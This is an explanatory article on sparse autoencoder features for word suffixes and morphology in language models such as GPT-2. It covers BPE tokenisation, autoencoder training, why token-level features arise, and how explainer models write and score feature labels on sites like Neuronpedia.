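# Sparse autoencoder features for word suffixes and morphology, and how they are labelled

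## Tokens, suffixes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and reconstructs them using a few active units out of many. Researchers train SAEs because the language model's own neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAE's units, called features, come closer to responding to one thing each, often a word ending such as "-ing" or "-er", or a fragment of a word. A second language model, the explainer, is given the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, called the label.

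A label such as "the suffix -ing" could mean that the feature responds to one particular unit of the model's vocabulary, to a spelling, or to a grammatical function, or that it mainly affects which word the model predicts next. Telling these apart requires knowing how text reaches the model and what a suffix is.

### How a tokeniser cuts text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokeniser, first splits the text into these units. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still study, uses a tokeniser based on byte-pair encoding (BPE). Its vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes, which for English correspond to single characters. The training procedure counts every adjacent pair of units in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary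 reaches a chosen size. For example, "i" and "n" become "in", and later "in" and "g" become "ing". Current models still use BPE. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes Llama 3's tokeniser and OpenAI's o200k_base as variants that differ mainly in how they pre-split text, their vocabulary size and their training text.

GPT-2's vocabulary numbers its tokens in the order of the merges. The single bytes take up 0 to 255, so "ing", number 278, was the 23rd merge. The tokeniser splits a new word by applying the merges in the order it learned them. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Thing", which the tokeniser splits into "T" and "hing", even though the vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing". Since "hing" is number 722 and "Th" is number 817, the tokeniser joins "h" to "ing" before it reaches the merge of "T" and "h". It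 splits the invented word "Thinging" into "T", "hing" and "ing".

Spaces and capitals also affect how a word is split. GPT-2's tokeniser attaches a space to the word after it, and most common English words, with their space, are a single token. The software developer Simon Willison lists " eats" and " apples" among them, so verbs and plurals ending in "-s" can have no separate token for the ending. A rarer form of the same word may be split. In the blog post *bpe blues*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist shows that " farther" is one token in the middle of a sentence, while " Farther" at the start of one becomes " F", "art" and "her", which puts the comparative "-er" inside a fragment that looks like a pronoun.

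### Suffixes, and letters that look like them

Linguists instead divide words into morphemes, the smallest parts that carry meaning or grammatical function. "Walked" has two morphemes, "walk" and "-ed". A suffix is a morpheme that attaches to the end of a stem. An inflectional suffix makes another form of the same word, as "-ed" makes the past tense of "walk" and "-s" makes the plural of "apple". A derivational suffix makes a new word, often a different part of speech, as "-able" turns the verb "desire" into the adjective "desirable".

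English inflection is fairly regular. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023) tested ChatGPT on inflecting invented words, and the top-ranked English form was always made by adding one suffix, with a few spelling adjustments. Familiar words need the same adjustments, such as doubling the "n" in "run" and dropping the "e" in "bake" before "-ing". A tokeniser that cut exactly before the suffix would therefore still leave stems like "runn" and "bak".

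Some suffixes can be either inflectional or derivational. The suffix "-er" is inflectional in "taller" and derivational in "teacher". Similarly, "-ing" marks an ongoing action in "she is building a shed", but forms a noun that can take a plural in "a tall building". The letters "ing" also often occur where they are not a suffix. "King" is a single morpheme, because removing "ing" leaves only "k", which is not a verb. "Ingredients" starts with "ing", where an English suffix cannot occur. A search for the string "ing" would return "dreaming", "king" and "ingredients", although only "dreaming" contains the suffix.

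BPE does not take morphology into account. *The Morphemic Origin of Zipf's Law* (2025) stresses that the algorithm optimises a purely statistical target, and that many frequent strings are not morphemes and many morphemes are not especially frequent. In *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding* (2020), BPE with a vocabulary of 20,000 units split "dreaming" into "dre" and "aming", "climbs" into "clim" and "bs", and "tumbled" into "t" and "umbled". WordPiece, a rival method, kept "dreaming" whole in the same comparison and correctly split "climbs" into "climb" and "s", but it split "tumbled" into "tum" and "bled". *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023) gives an example with a derived word, "undesirable", which BPE splits into "undesi" and "rable".

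Tokenisers sometimes split words where a linguist would. The tokeniser of BERT, an earlier Google model, divides "fishing" into "fish" and "##ing" (the "##" marks a continuation). *How Adults Understand What Young Children Say* (2022) describes BERT's tokenisation as an approximation of morphological segmentation in English, with many exceptions. *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (2020) compared token boundaries with morpheme boundaries from a lexical database, weighting each word by its frequency in Wikipedia. BPE missed most of the English boundaries, which the paper attributes partly to the tokeniser storing common derived words whole. The unigram method, which picks the most probable division of a word under a simple statistical model, matched the morpheme boundaries more closely.

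An ending such as "-ing" can thus reach a model as a token of its own, as the tail of a fragment like "aming", or inside a token that covers the whole word. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), which ran the GPT-2 tokeniser on artificial languages with English-derived stems, likewise found that markers such as "-ing" could remain recognisable as pieces, but token and morpheme boundaries did not have to coincide. This variation does not necessarily prevent models from handling suffixes. In the tests on invented words, ChatGPT's accuracy did not differ significantly with the number of tokens in a word. This null result on a small set of words is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a model that somewhere combines the different tokenised forms of an ending. If the model does so, it is reasonable to look for a feature for the ending itself in its activations.

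### The autoencoder in equations

A language model computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each token at each layer. In GPT-2 and similar models, this vector can depend on all earlier tokens but not on later ones. Two occurrences of the token "ing" can therefore have different vectors when different text precedes them. An autoencoder trained on these vectors has no access to the text itself.

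Write x for one activation vector. The encoder turns it into a list f with one number, or activation, for each feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc measures how far x points in one particular direction, and the bias b_enc shifts the threshold. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature either fires with some positive strength or does nothing. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

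x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. If only features 7 and 30 fire on some token, with activations of 4 and 1.5, the rebuilt vector is b_dec plus 4 times the direction of feature 7 plus 1.5 times the direction of feature 30. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared error is small when the copy is good. The penalty is the sum of all the activations (5.5 in the example) multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ gives fewer or weaker firings and a worse copy.

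Details vary between groups. Bricken and colleagues subtract the decoder's bias from x before encoding. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use one matrix for the encoder and its transpose for the decoder. They also hold every direction at a fixed length, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations, without increasing sparsity. In the TopK variant of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty.

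There are usually many more features than numbers in x. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features and studied the one with 4,096 closely; Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million features on GPT-4. The number is deliberately large because of a working hypothesis, called superposition, that a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction. Under this hypothesis, the directions can overlap without much interference because few properties are present at once.

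The loss has no term for grammar, meaning or the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues point out that, because training ignores how a direction affects the model's output, they can use those effects afterwards as an independent check. A feature is a direction that helped reconstruct activations using few directions at a time, and the claim that it is a suffix feature is a hypothesis somebody adds later.

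### What a feature page shows

The public website Neuronpedia has a page for each feature of many published autoencoders. A typical page is for feature 18298 of an autoencoder that Joseph Bloom trained on the layer 6 activations of GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2. This autoencoder has 24,576 features.

The labels are at the top, each with the name of its explainer. For this feature, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "words containing the suffix '-ing'" and GPT-4o mini wrote "progressive verb forms ending in 'ing'". The two labels are close, but only the first covers adjectives such as "interesting".

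The usual evidence for a feature's label is its top-activating examples, the snippets of a text sample on which the feature fires most strongly. For this autoencoder, the sample is 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each (about 3.1 million tokens) from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Top examples show only the feature's strongest activations, and its weaker ones may follow a different pattern.

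Activation density is the share of tokens on which a feature is active at all. This feature's density is 0.049%, or about one token in 2,000, which would come to roughly 1,500 firings over a sample of that size. A density this low can rule out labels that are too broad. For instance, the feature could not fire on every plural noun in ordinary English, even if its top examples were all plural nouns.

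Two more lists, headed "positive logits" and "negative logits", show the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. A logit is the score a model assigns to a vocabulary item as a candidate for the next token. Both lists come from multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which converts the final activation vector into logits, and sorting the results. For feature 18298, the most promoted token is "redients" (1.28), which is "ingredients" without its first three letters. Next are "tons" (1.20) and "lass" (1.08), with "ham" (0.93) a little further down. The most suppressed token is "ngth" (−0.69).

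These lists are approximate because the multiplication skips the layers between the feature and the output matrix. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, so a direction at layer 6 passes through half the network before it reaches that matrix. Cunningham and colleagues use ablation, a slower and more direct method. They remove a feature from the activations while the model runs and record which scores change.

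### Four readings of a suffix feature

The label "-ing" could describe several kinds of feature. The narrowest is a token feature, which fires on one or a few particular tokens whatever their role in the word, so it would fire on GPT-2's token 278 wherever that token appeared. A word-ending feature fires on words or pieces that share a final spelling across different tokens, such as "ing", "hing" and "aming". A grammatical feature follows a property however the word spells it, so a plural feature fires on "mice" as well as "apples". An output feature is best described by the next tokens it makes more likely, even if the tokens it fires on also have something in common.

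Ordinary text seldom separates these readings, because the token "ing" is very often the suffix and the suffix is always spelled the same way. Separating them requires words chosen for that purpose.

| Readings | Test word or context | What each reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Token or word-ending | "Thing", in GPT-2 "T" + "hing" | A token feature for "ing" is silent; a word-ending feature for "-ing" fires on "hing" |
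| Token or grammatical | " apples", one token in GPT-2 | A token feature for "s" is silent; a plural feature fires |
| Word-ending or grammatical | "king" | A word-ending feature for "-ing" fires; a feature for progressive verbs is silent |
| Token or output | A separate apostrophe token after "let" and after "don" | A token feature for the apostrophe fires on both; an output feature for "s" fires after "let" only |
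| Word-ending or output | "undesirable", cut as "undesi" + "rable" | A word-ending feature for "-able" fires on "rable"; an output feature that promotes "rable" fires one token earlier |
| Grammatical or output | "The apples" and "She peeled the apples" | A plural feature fires on both; an output feature for " are" fires on the opening subject only |

Contexts used to test for a grammatical feature must differ before the token being studied, because the model processes text from left to right. GPT-2's tokeniser splits " Rob's" into " Rob" and "'s", and the "'s" token serves both as the possessive and as a short form of "is". "Rob's coat" and "Rob's late" keep the token and spelling constant, but their activation vectors at "'s" are identical because the model has not yet processed "coat" or "late". A usable pair would be "I borrowed Rob's" and "I think Rob's", which differ before "'s". However,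 these contexts also differ in which words are likely to follow, so an output feature could distinguish them as well as a grammatical one.

A feature examined by Cunningham and colleagues supports the apostrophe row of the table. It fires mostly on apostrophes, especially at high activations, and more weakly on other punctuation. It does not fire on every apostrophe, although the top examples alone would suggest that "apostrophes" is a complete label. The researchers found two more apostrophe features that fire in other contexts, one in forms like "they'll" and one in forms like "don't". Ablating the original feature lowered the score of a following "s" more than that of any other token. "An apostrophe about to be followed by 's'" is therefore a better description than "apostrophes", and a list of the tokens the feature fires on would not have revealed the "s". The researchers looked for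 features with clean patterns, so the case shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

These readings need not exclude one another, since feature 18298 can be described both by the tokens it activates on and by its effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues say a useful decomposition should explain when each feature is active and how it affects later computation, and that the two explanations should agree. The agreement is not obvious here, since "redients" is unlikely to follow a progressive verb.

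## Why autoencoders learn features for word fragments

Sparse autoencoders learn many features for single tokens and word fragments, even though the training loss contains nothing about words. This is largely because each activation vector in the training data depends heavily on the current token, and a small number of tokens make up most of any text.

### How many features follow single tokens

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied Joseph Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, which include feature 18298. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs of adjacent tokens. The figures add up to more than 100%, so some features count towards both.

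Dooms and Wilhelm ran the model on single tokens, each preceded only by the marker that opens a text, and recorded which features fired. At layer 8, 76% of the features fired on at least one such token. This is an upper bound on the share of token features, because a feature that fires on a lone token may mostly respond to something else in running text. When they used the lone tokens to predict what activates each of these features, the prediction matched the top token for 39% of them and at least one token for 66%. A minority of layer 8 features responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features showed more interesting semantic behaviour.

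Running the same test across GPT-2's whole vocabulary could distinguish a token feature for "ing" from a word-ending feature, which would also fire on "hing" and " king". The test is less useful for identifying grammatical features, because "ing" alone doesn't show whether it ends a verb.

Dooms and Wilhelm also described the first 21 features of the layer 8 autoencoder by hand. Nine each fire on a single token or word, such as "told", "With" or the fragment "Ste". Another fires on "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf", which have no obvious connection. One fires on "s" only after a number, as in "20s", but an explainer could easily label it "plural -s".

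The share of token features depends on the size of the autoencoder. Bloom trained autoencoders of different sizes on layer 8, and Dooms and Wilhelm found that the small ones lack the capacity to represent individual tokens. Medium-sized ones have features for groups of tokens, and the largest have features for specific tokens. Researchers call this division of broad features into more specific ones feature splitting.

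### Frequency and the training loss

Dooms and Wilhelm give two causes for these features. One is that the last few tokens largely determine the activation vector. They gave GPT-2 Small only the last few tokens of a text and compared the resulting vector with the one from the full text. Three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full-text vector well at every layer.

The other cause is imbalance in the training text. In OpenWebText, many short sequences of tokens occur millions of times more often than an arbitrary sequence of the same length, so the autoencoder repeatedly trains on nearly identical vectors. Dooms and Wilhelm found that at layers 5, 8 and 11, the reconstruction error for a single token falls as the token becomes more frequent, as expected if this repetition shapes what the autoencoder learns. Common tokens also activate fewer features. The effect is weaker for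 pairs of tokens, possibly because common pairs consist of common tokens.

The loss from the previous section shows how frequency combines with the size of a component. Suppose that some property, such as the presence of a particular fragment, adds a component of size x to the activation vector along a direction of its own. If the autoencoder has no feature for the property, the squared error includes x² each time the property occurs. A feature with activation f replaces that cost with

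(x − f)² + λf

The cheapest activation is f = x − λ/2, provided that x is larger than λ/2. The cost is then λx − λ²/4, and subtracting it from x² gives a saving of (x − λ/2)². If the property occurs on a share p of all tokens, the feature lowers the average loss by

p(x − λ/2)²

The table applies this formula to a common word fragment and a rarer topic, with λ = 1.

| Property | Share of tokens, p | Size, x | Saving at each firing | Average saving |
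|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word fragment | 0.005 | 4 | 12.25 | 0.061 |
| Topic | 0.0005 | 6 | 30.25 | 0.015 |

The topic has the larger component and reduces the loss more each time it occurs, but the fragment occurs ten times as often and reduces the loss four times as much overall. To match the fragment, the topic would need a component of about 11.6 or would have to occur on about 0.2% of tokens. These figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes that directions do not overlap. When they do, the reduction from a feature also depends on which other features are active. A TopK autoencoder has no λ, but frequent and large components still dominate its squared error.

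*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that, at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, 66.5% of the features that respond to a single token respond to one ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency. Only 5.7% respond to one of the thousand most frequent tokens, which are mostly function words such as "the" and "of", although the account above predicts that the most common tokens should get their own features first. The paper suggests that the model represents function words through their context, which makes a fixed representation for them less necessary.

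The comparison changes after adjusting for how few tokens are very frequent. The top thousand tokens make up about 2% of GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary, but their share of single-token features is nearly three times that. For the middle band, ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, the share of features is 3.7 times the share of the vocabulary, and for tokens ranked lower it is about a third. Frequency therefore explains why rare tokens seldom get their own features, but not why the middle band is more overrepresented than the top thousand. The token "ing" was one of the tokenizer's earliest merges, so it is common enough to be a likely candidate for its own feature.

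### Supplying the token separately

If token features exist mainly to rebuild the current token, an autoencoder that receives this part of the answer for free should need fewer of them. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this by adding a lookup table to the decoder, with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

Here t is the current token. Each table entry starts as the activation the model produces for that token without context, and training then adjusts it. The encoder stays the same, so the features can still respond to the token, but doing so has little benefit. In the calculation above, the table shrinks x for anything that follows from the token alone.

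On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, these tokenised autoencoders matched ordinary ones in reconstruction while using about 25% fewer active features. They reached the ordinary autoencoders' final scores 6 to 10 times faster across the layers tested. Fewer than 5% of their features fired strongly on any single token. On Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model, the table again improved reconstruction at all three layers that Dooms and Wilhelm tried, though they trained those autoencoders only briefly.

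To see whether the remaining features were more meaningful, they rated 20 features from each of five autoencoders for complexity and consistency, without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. Complexity ranged from 1, for single tokens, to 5, for deep semantic content. Consistency measured how closely a feature's activations matched its pattern.

| Layer 8 autoencoder | Complexity | Consistency |
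|---|---|---|
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with lookup table | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with lookup table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Bloom's, no lookup table | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The TopK pair gives the cleaner comparison, since Dooms and Wilhelm report that human error kept the table in their standard autoencoder from training. The rise from 1.7 to 3.0 is large, but Bloom's autoencoder reached 2.5 without a table, so other differences in training matter too. The ratings cover 20 features per autoencoder, and Dooms and Wilhelm call them preliminary.

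Four of the first 25 features of the tokenised TopK autoencoder still respond to parts of words: two fire on the second token of a word, one on a single letter inside a Polish word, and one on the pieces "i", "fi" and "ani". The lookup table cannot encode whether a token is the second in a word, because the same token can also begin a word or stand alone. A feature for second tokens therefore has to depend on the preceding token, as a feature for a suffix in a split word would.

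### Token features from the start of training

Features for tokens and features for meanings also develop differently as the language model is trained. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) follows features through the training of Pythia, a family of models with 154 published checkpoints, or saved copies, each. Its method, SAE-Track, trains an autoencoder on the first checkpoint, uses it as the starting point for the next checkpoint's autoencoder, and so on to the end. This lets researchers follow a feature by its number, although the feature's meaning may change along the way.

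Their progress measure asks when the inputs that belong to a feature come to look alike inside the model. For each feature, they take the 25 places in the text where it fires most strongly at the end of training. At every checkpoint t, they compute the average cosine similarity between the activation vectors at those places (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular). They then subtract the average for random places:

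M(t) = average similarity within the feature's examples − average similarity of random examples

For token features, the measure is high from the first checkpoint, when the model's weights are still random. This makes sense because 25 occurrences of one token enter the model as the same vector. For concept features, such as one for user authentication that fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()", the measure starts low and rises gradually. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran SAE-Track in reverse, from the last checkpoint to the first, so the order of training the autoencoders does not explain it.

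Features for morphological variants, such as "arrive" and "arrives", fall between the two groups. Xu and colleagues call them weak concept-level features and explain in an appendix that repetition inflates their scores. They describe a feature with 25 examples, 10 of "-ing" and 15 of "-ed". These examples form 300 pairs, and in 150 of them both endings are the same. If each ending is a single token, those 150 pairs score high before the model has learned any connection between "-ing" and "-ed". The middling score is therefore weak evidence that the model represents morphology early in training. The better evidence that it learns to connect the endings is that the examples form separate clusters at the start of training and a single cluster later.

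The example feature in the appendix responds to forms of the verb "utilize" rather than to a particular suffix. Of its 18 snippets, 12 contain "utilized", three "utilizing" and three "utilize". The label "words ending in -ed" would therefore be wrong, even though it fits two thirds of the snippets.

A token feature can also narrow during training to one sense of its token. At the first checkpoint, one feature fired on "firm" in both "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". By the last checkpoint, its top examples were all about companies. The label "the word 'firm'" would fit the early feature but be too broad for the later one. Xu and colleagues assigned such descriptions by hand from top-activating examples, and they acknowledge that this is subjective.

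### Training on neighbouring tokens and longer passages

Standard training treats every token as a separate example, so the loss does not account for neighbouring tokens usually sharing a topic. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that autoencoders find so many shallow features because of this omission, not because language models lack deeper structure. Their version reserves 20% of the features for high-level content. An added loss term falls when the activations of these features on neighbouring tokens resemble each other more than they resemble activations from other texts. The other 80% help to reconstruct whatever the high-level features leave out.

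A feature that fires on "ing" but not on the next token fits poorly into the high-level group. Bhalla and colleagues give "plural noun" as an example of a property that changes from token to token. Their method should therefore move suffix features into the low-level group rather than remove them. Their results on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B are consistent with this. Probes trained on the temporal features were better than probes trained on ordinary autoencoder features at identifying the subject of a passage and which passage a token came from. The two kinds of probe identified parts of speech about equally well.

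The balance depends on training choices. In tests on Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour. Probe accuracy rose by 0.11 for the source passage and fell by 0.10 for parts of speech. Giving half the features to the high-level group had a similar effect. An autoencoder that favours longer-range content can therefore lose grammatical information.

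These differences barely show up in the usual quality measures. On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal autoencoder accounted for 75% of the variance in the activations, and the two ordinary autoencoders accounted for 75% and 76%. Its labels also received the same automatic score as theirs, 0.83. A good average label score therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found more than surface features.

The Mean-Chunk autoencoder in *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is trained to reconstruct the average of the activation vectors over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. The earlier calculation suggests why this should discourage features for fragments. If a fragment adds a component of 4 to one token's vector in a passage of 32, its component in the average is only 0.125, which is below λ/2 and too small to justify a feature. A topic that adds 6 to every token's vector still adds 6 to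 the average.

The study used Qwen3.5-9B-Base and sampled 1,000 features from each autoencoder. A language model judged each feature from ten strong examples, all from different documents. A feature passed as high-level if one concept accounted for at least six examples and no surface rule could explain the pattern. The pass rate was 17.2% for a standard token-level autoencoder, 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 16.8% for the temporal autoencoder. The temporal autoencoder therefore did not show the advantage it had in the tests by Bhalla and colleagues.

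The other 82.8% are not all token features. A feature also fails if it has no clear pattern or if it follows "local syntax", which the judge's instructions count as a surface rule along with exact tokens and punctuation. A feature that perfectly tracked the grammatical plural, including "mice", could therefore fail for the same reason as one for the token "s", so the test cannot show how many features respond to morphology. The study's labels are limited in a related way because Wang and colleagues told their explainer not to look for a trigger token. That instruction suits features for whole passages but would rule out an accurate label for a feature that fires on "ing".

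### Training artefact or fair picture

The results with temporal and chunk-level autoencoders show that a different training method can find more topics in a model's activations, but not that token features misrepresent those activations. Mean-Chunk in particular describes passage averages, and averaging cancels out or shrinks most of the information about individual tokens.

Direct measurements suggest that the current token is prominent. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the vector at the end of a prompt with the vector each token in the vocabulary produces on its own. More than 20% of the time, the nearest vector came from the prompt's last token or a version of it that differed only in spacing or capitals. This held at every layer they examined, and even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

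Some individual neurons also respond to word fragments. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in each. The most common kind was the unigram neuron, which fires roughly when the current token is one particular word or part of a word. These neurons were mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, there were also alphabet neurons, which fire most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Neurons that responded to plurals or verb forms occurred at all depths.

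Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for tokens, spelling and grammar without using an autoencoder, so the models themselves must have such units. How common these units are is less certain. Only 1% to 5% of neurons matched across models, and they sorted the matching neurons partly with automatic tests for token strings and grammatical tags. They note that neurons for meanings are much harder to test for automatically.

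Features also depend on particular tokens in models other than GPT-2. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features in several models, including the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. It chose the features that ranked highest as candidates for reasoning, which therefore seemed to concern something more abstract than a word. For each feature, it measured how much of the total activation fell on 30 tokens. Depending on the model, layer and text, between 30% and 78% of the features had more than half of their activation on those tokens.

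The evidence therefore suggests that token features reflect information that is really in the activations, but the number of them depends largely on the method. For the same language model, the number changes with the size of the autoencoder and drops sharply when a lookup table supplies the token. The loss also doesn't measure how the model uses each component of the activations, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for "ing" just because the token is common and has a large effect on the activations, even if later layers make little use of it.

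## How a feature gets its label and its score

The autoencoder that contains feature 18298 has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model, called the explainer, to label each feature from a small selection of evidence. A scorer, which can be the same model or a different one, then uses the label to predict where the feature fires. The explainer may label an "-ing" feature as a token, a spelling or a verb form depending on which evidence it receives, and a wrong label can get a high score on some tests.

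### From activations to a label

Researchers first used this method on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, over 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens and recorded how strongly each neuron fired on each token. They then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron, written as lists of tokens with their activations, and GPT-4 returned a short explanation. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of these explanations, roughly 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but the vast majority scored poorly.

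OpenAI also acknowledged that these explanations describe only what a neuron responds to. A neuron that fires on full stops might make a capital letter more likely in the next word or help the model count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would fit both. The same distinction applies between token features, which respond to particular tokens, and output features, which make particular tokens more likely to come next.

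Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that labels and scores autoencoder features. It starts by running the language model and the autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text, in passages of 256 tokens. The choice of text affects how many features can be labelled. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired on this sample, so the pipeline had no examples to label them from. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired.

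For each feature that fires often enough, the pipeline selects 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marks the active tokens and lists the activation strengths after each snippet. In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a feature for idioms, with snippets such as "he was <<over the moon>> to find". If a feature fired on the second half of "dreaming", the explainer would receive "dre<<aming>>", which shows that the word is split. If it fired on " apples", the marks would surround the whole word and would not show whether the feature responds to that word, to the plural or to the final "s".

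The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives instructions to describe concisely what the examples have in common and not to focus on giving examples of important tokens. The second instruction makes sense for a feature about a topic, but not for a token feature, which is fully described by naming the token.

Paulo and colleagues found that asking the explainer to reason step by step did not significantly improve its labels, and that labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as Llama's. In EleutherAI's earlier tests, giving the explainer the promoted tokens did not significantly raise scores either, and tended to make the labels vaguer.

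Finally, the pipeline stores the explainer's answer as the label. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200, and nobody can read every answer at that scale. Some stored labels don't describe a feature. For example, one Gemma 3 12B feature on Neuronpedia is labelled with a message from the explainer that the lists it received appear to be incomplete.

Most labels still come from observing where features fire. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this step by inserting a feature's direction into a language model and training the model's later layers to write a label for it.

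### Top examples or the whole range

Bills and colleagues showed the explainer only the examples that activated the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling at random from all of a feature's activations, and with sampling equally from each tenth of the activation range. They tested the resulting labels on more than 500 features. Each test used 100 snippets on which the feature fired, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 on which it did not.

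Labels written from top examples were more concise and better at ruling out snippets where the feature was inactive, but they missed many of the weaker activations and had lower average scores. Labels written from the whole range of activations did better on weak activations, but some were too broad to be informative. The two ways of sampling the whole range gave very similar scores.

A suffix feature could easily get a different label under each method. Suppose its strongest activations are all on verbs, as in "she is building a shed", and its weaker ones include "interesting" and "a tall building". An explainer given only the strongest activations would probably produce the label "progressive verbs", while one given examples from the whole range might produce "words ending in -ing". The second label covers more of the activations but isn't necessarily better. EleutherAI notes that weak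 activations tend to be less related to what the feature represents, especially in smaller autoencoders. If "interesting" activates the feature only because the feature's direction overlaps with another feature's, the label should leave it out.

A test that uses only the examples that activate a feature most strongly cannot detect this difference. Paulo and colleagues criticise the common practice of writing labels from such examples and then scoring the labels on a similarly narrow set.

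### What Neuronpedia's method names mean

Neuronpedia shows the name of a method next to each label, which indicates what evidence the explainer had. The oldest method, *oai_token-act-pair*, is that of Bills and colleagues, adapted to newer models. In May 2025 the site added *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a version that includes the tokens a feature promotes. The site also has its own methods, *np_max-act*, *np_max-act-logits* and *np_acts-logits-general*, and lists the settings for each on its page.

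| Method name | What the explainer receives | Label requested |
|---|---|---|
| oai_token-act-pair | Top snippets as lists of tokens with their activations | A description |
| np_token-act-pair-logits | The same, plus the top promoted tokens | A shorter description |
| np_max-act | The most active token in each top snippet, with 24 tokens of text around it | A few words |
| np_max-act-logits | The same, plus the token after each most active token and the top 10 promoted tokens | A few words, or "say" and a pattern |
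| np_acts-logits-general | The same lists as np_max-act-logits | 3 to 20 words, with fewer instructions |

The last row relies partly on the explainer's output for one Gemma 3 27B feature. The explainer mistakenly returned its entire working instead of a label, and Neuronpedia stored all of it. The working includes the names of the four lists and the instructions, which rule out phrases such as "words related to" and the word "tokens".

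Neuronpedia asks for short labels because longer ones take more time to read and fill up the interface (Lin 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). For word fragments, however, short labels often omit the words needed to make them clear. A Gemma 2 2B feature with the example "non-consecutively" has the np_max-act-logits label "con", which could refer to a token, a prefix or the first letters of a word. The label "ing" would be ambiguous in the same way.

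The list of following tokens lets an explainer identify features that fire just before a particular token. Lin describes a Gemma 2 2B feature that the older method labelled "citation numbers". The next token was "8" in every top snippet, and np_max-act-logits labelled the feature "say 8". A feature that fires on stems just before a separate "ing" token could likewise get the label "say ing".

These "say" labels seem to describe an effect on the model's output, but the token that follows an activation is only evidence about the text. Lin notes that the promoted tokens of the "say 8" feature are unrelated to 8. The feature may still raise the score of "8" through later layers, and ablating it would show whether it does.

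Promoted tokens can also make a label worse. For feature 18298, all three methods that show them would give the explainer "redients" and "tons" along with the "-ing" words. The explainer might leave those fragments out of its label, or it might describe a false pattern that covers both the fragments and the "-ing" words.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Once a feature has a label, the scorer tries to use it to predict the feature's activations. Bills and colleagues introduced simulation. The scorer reads the label and a snippet, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a:

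r = cov(s, a) / (σ_s σ_a)

Here cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Researchers usually test on a mixture of top-activating and random snippets, because simulation takes a lot of compute and a purely random sample would contain very few activations.

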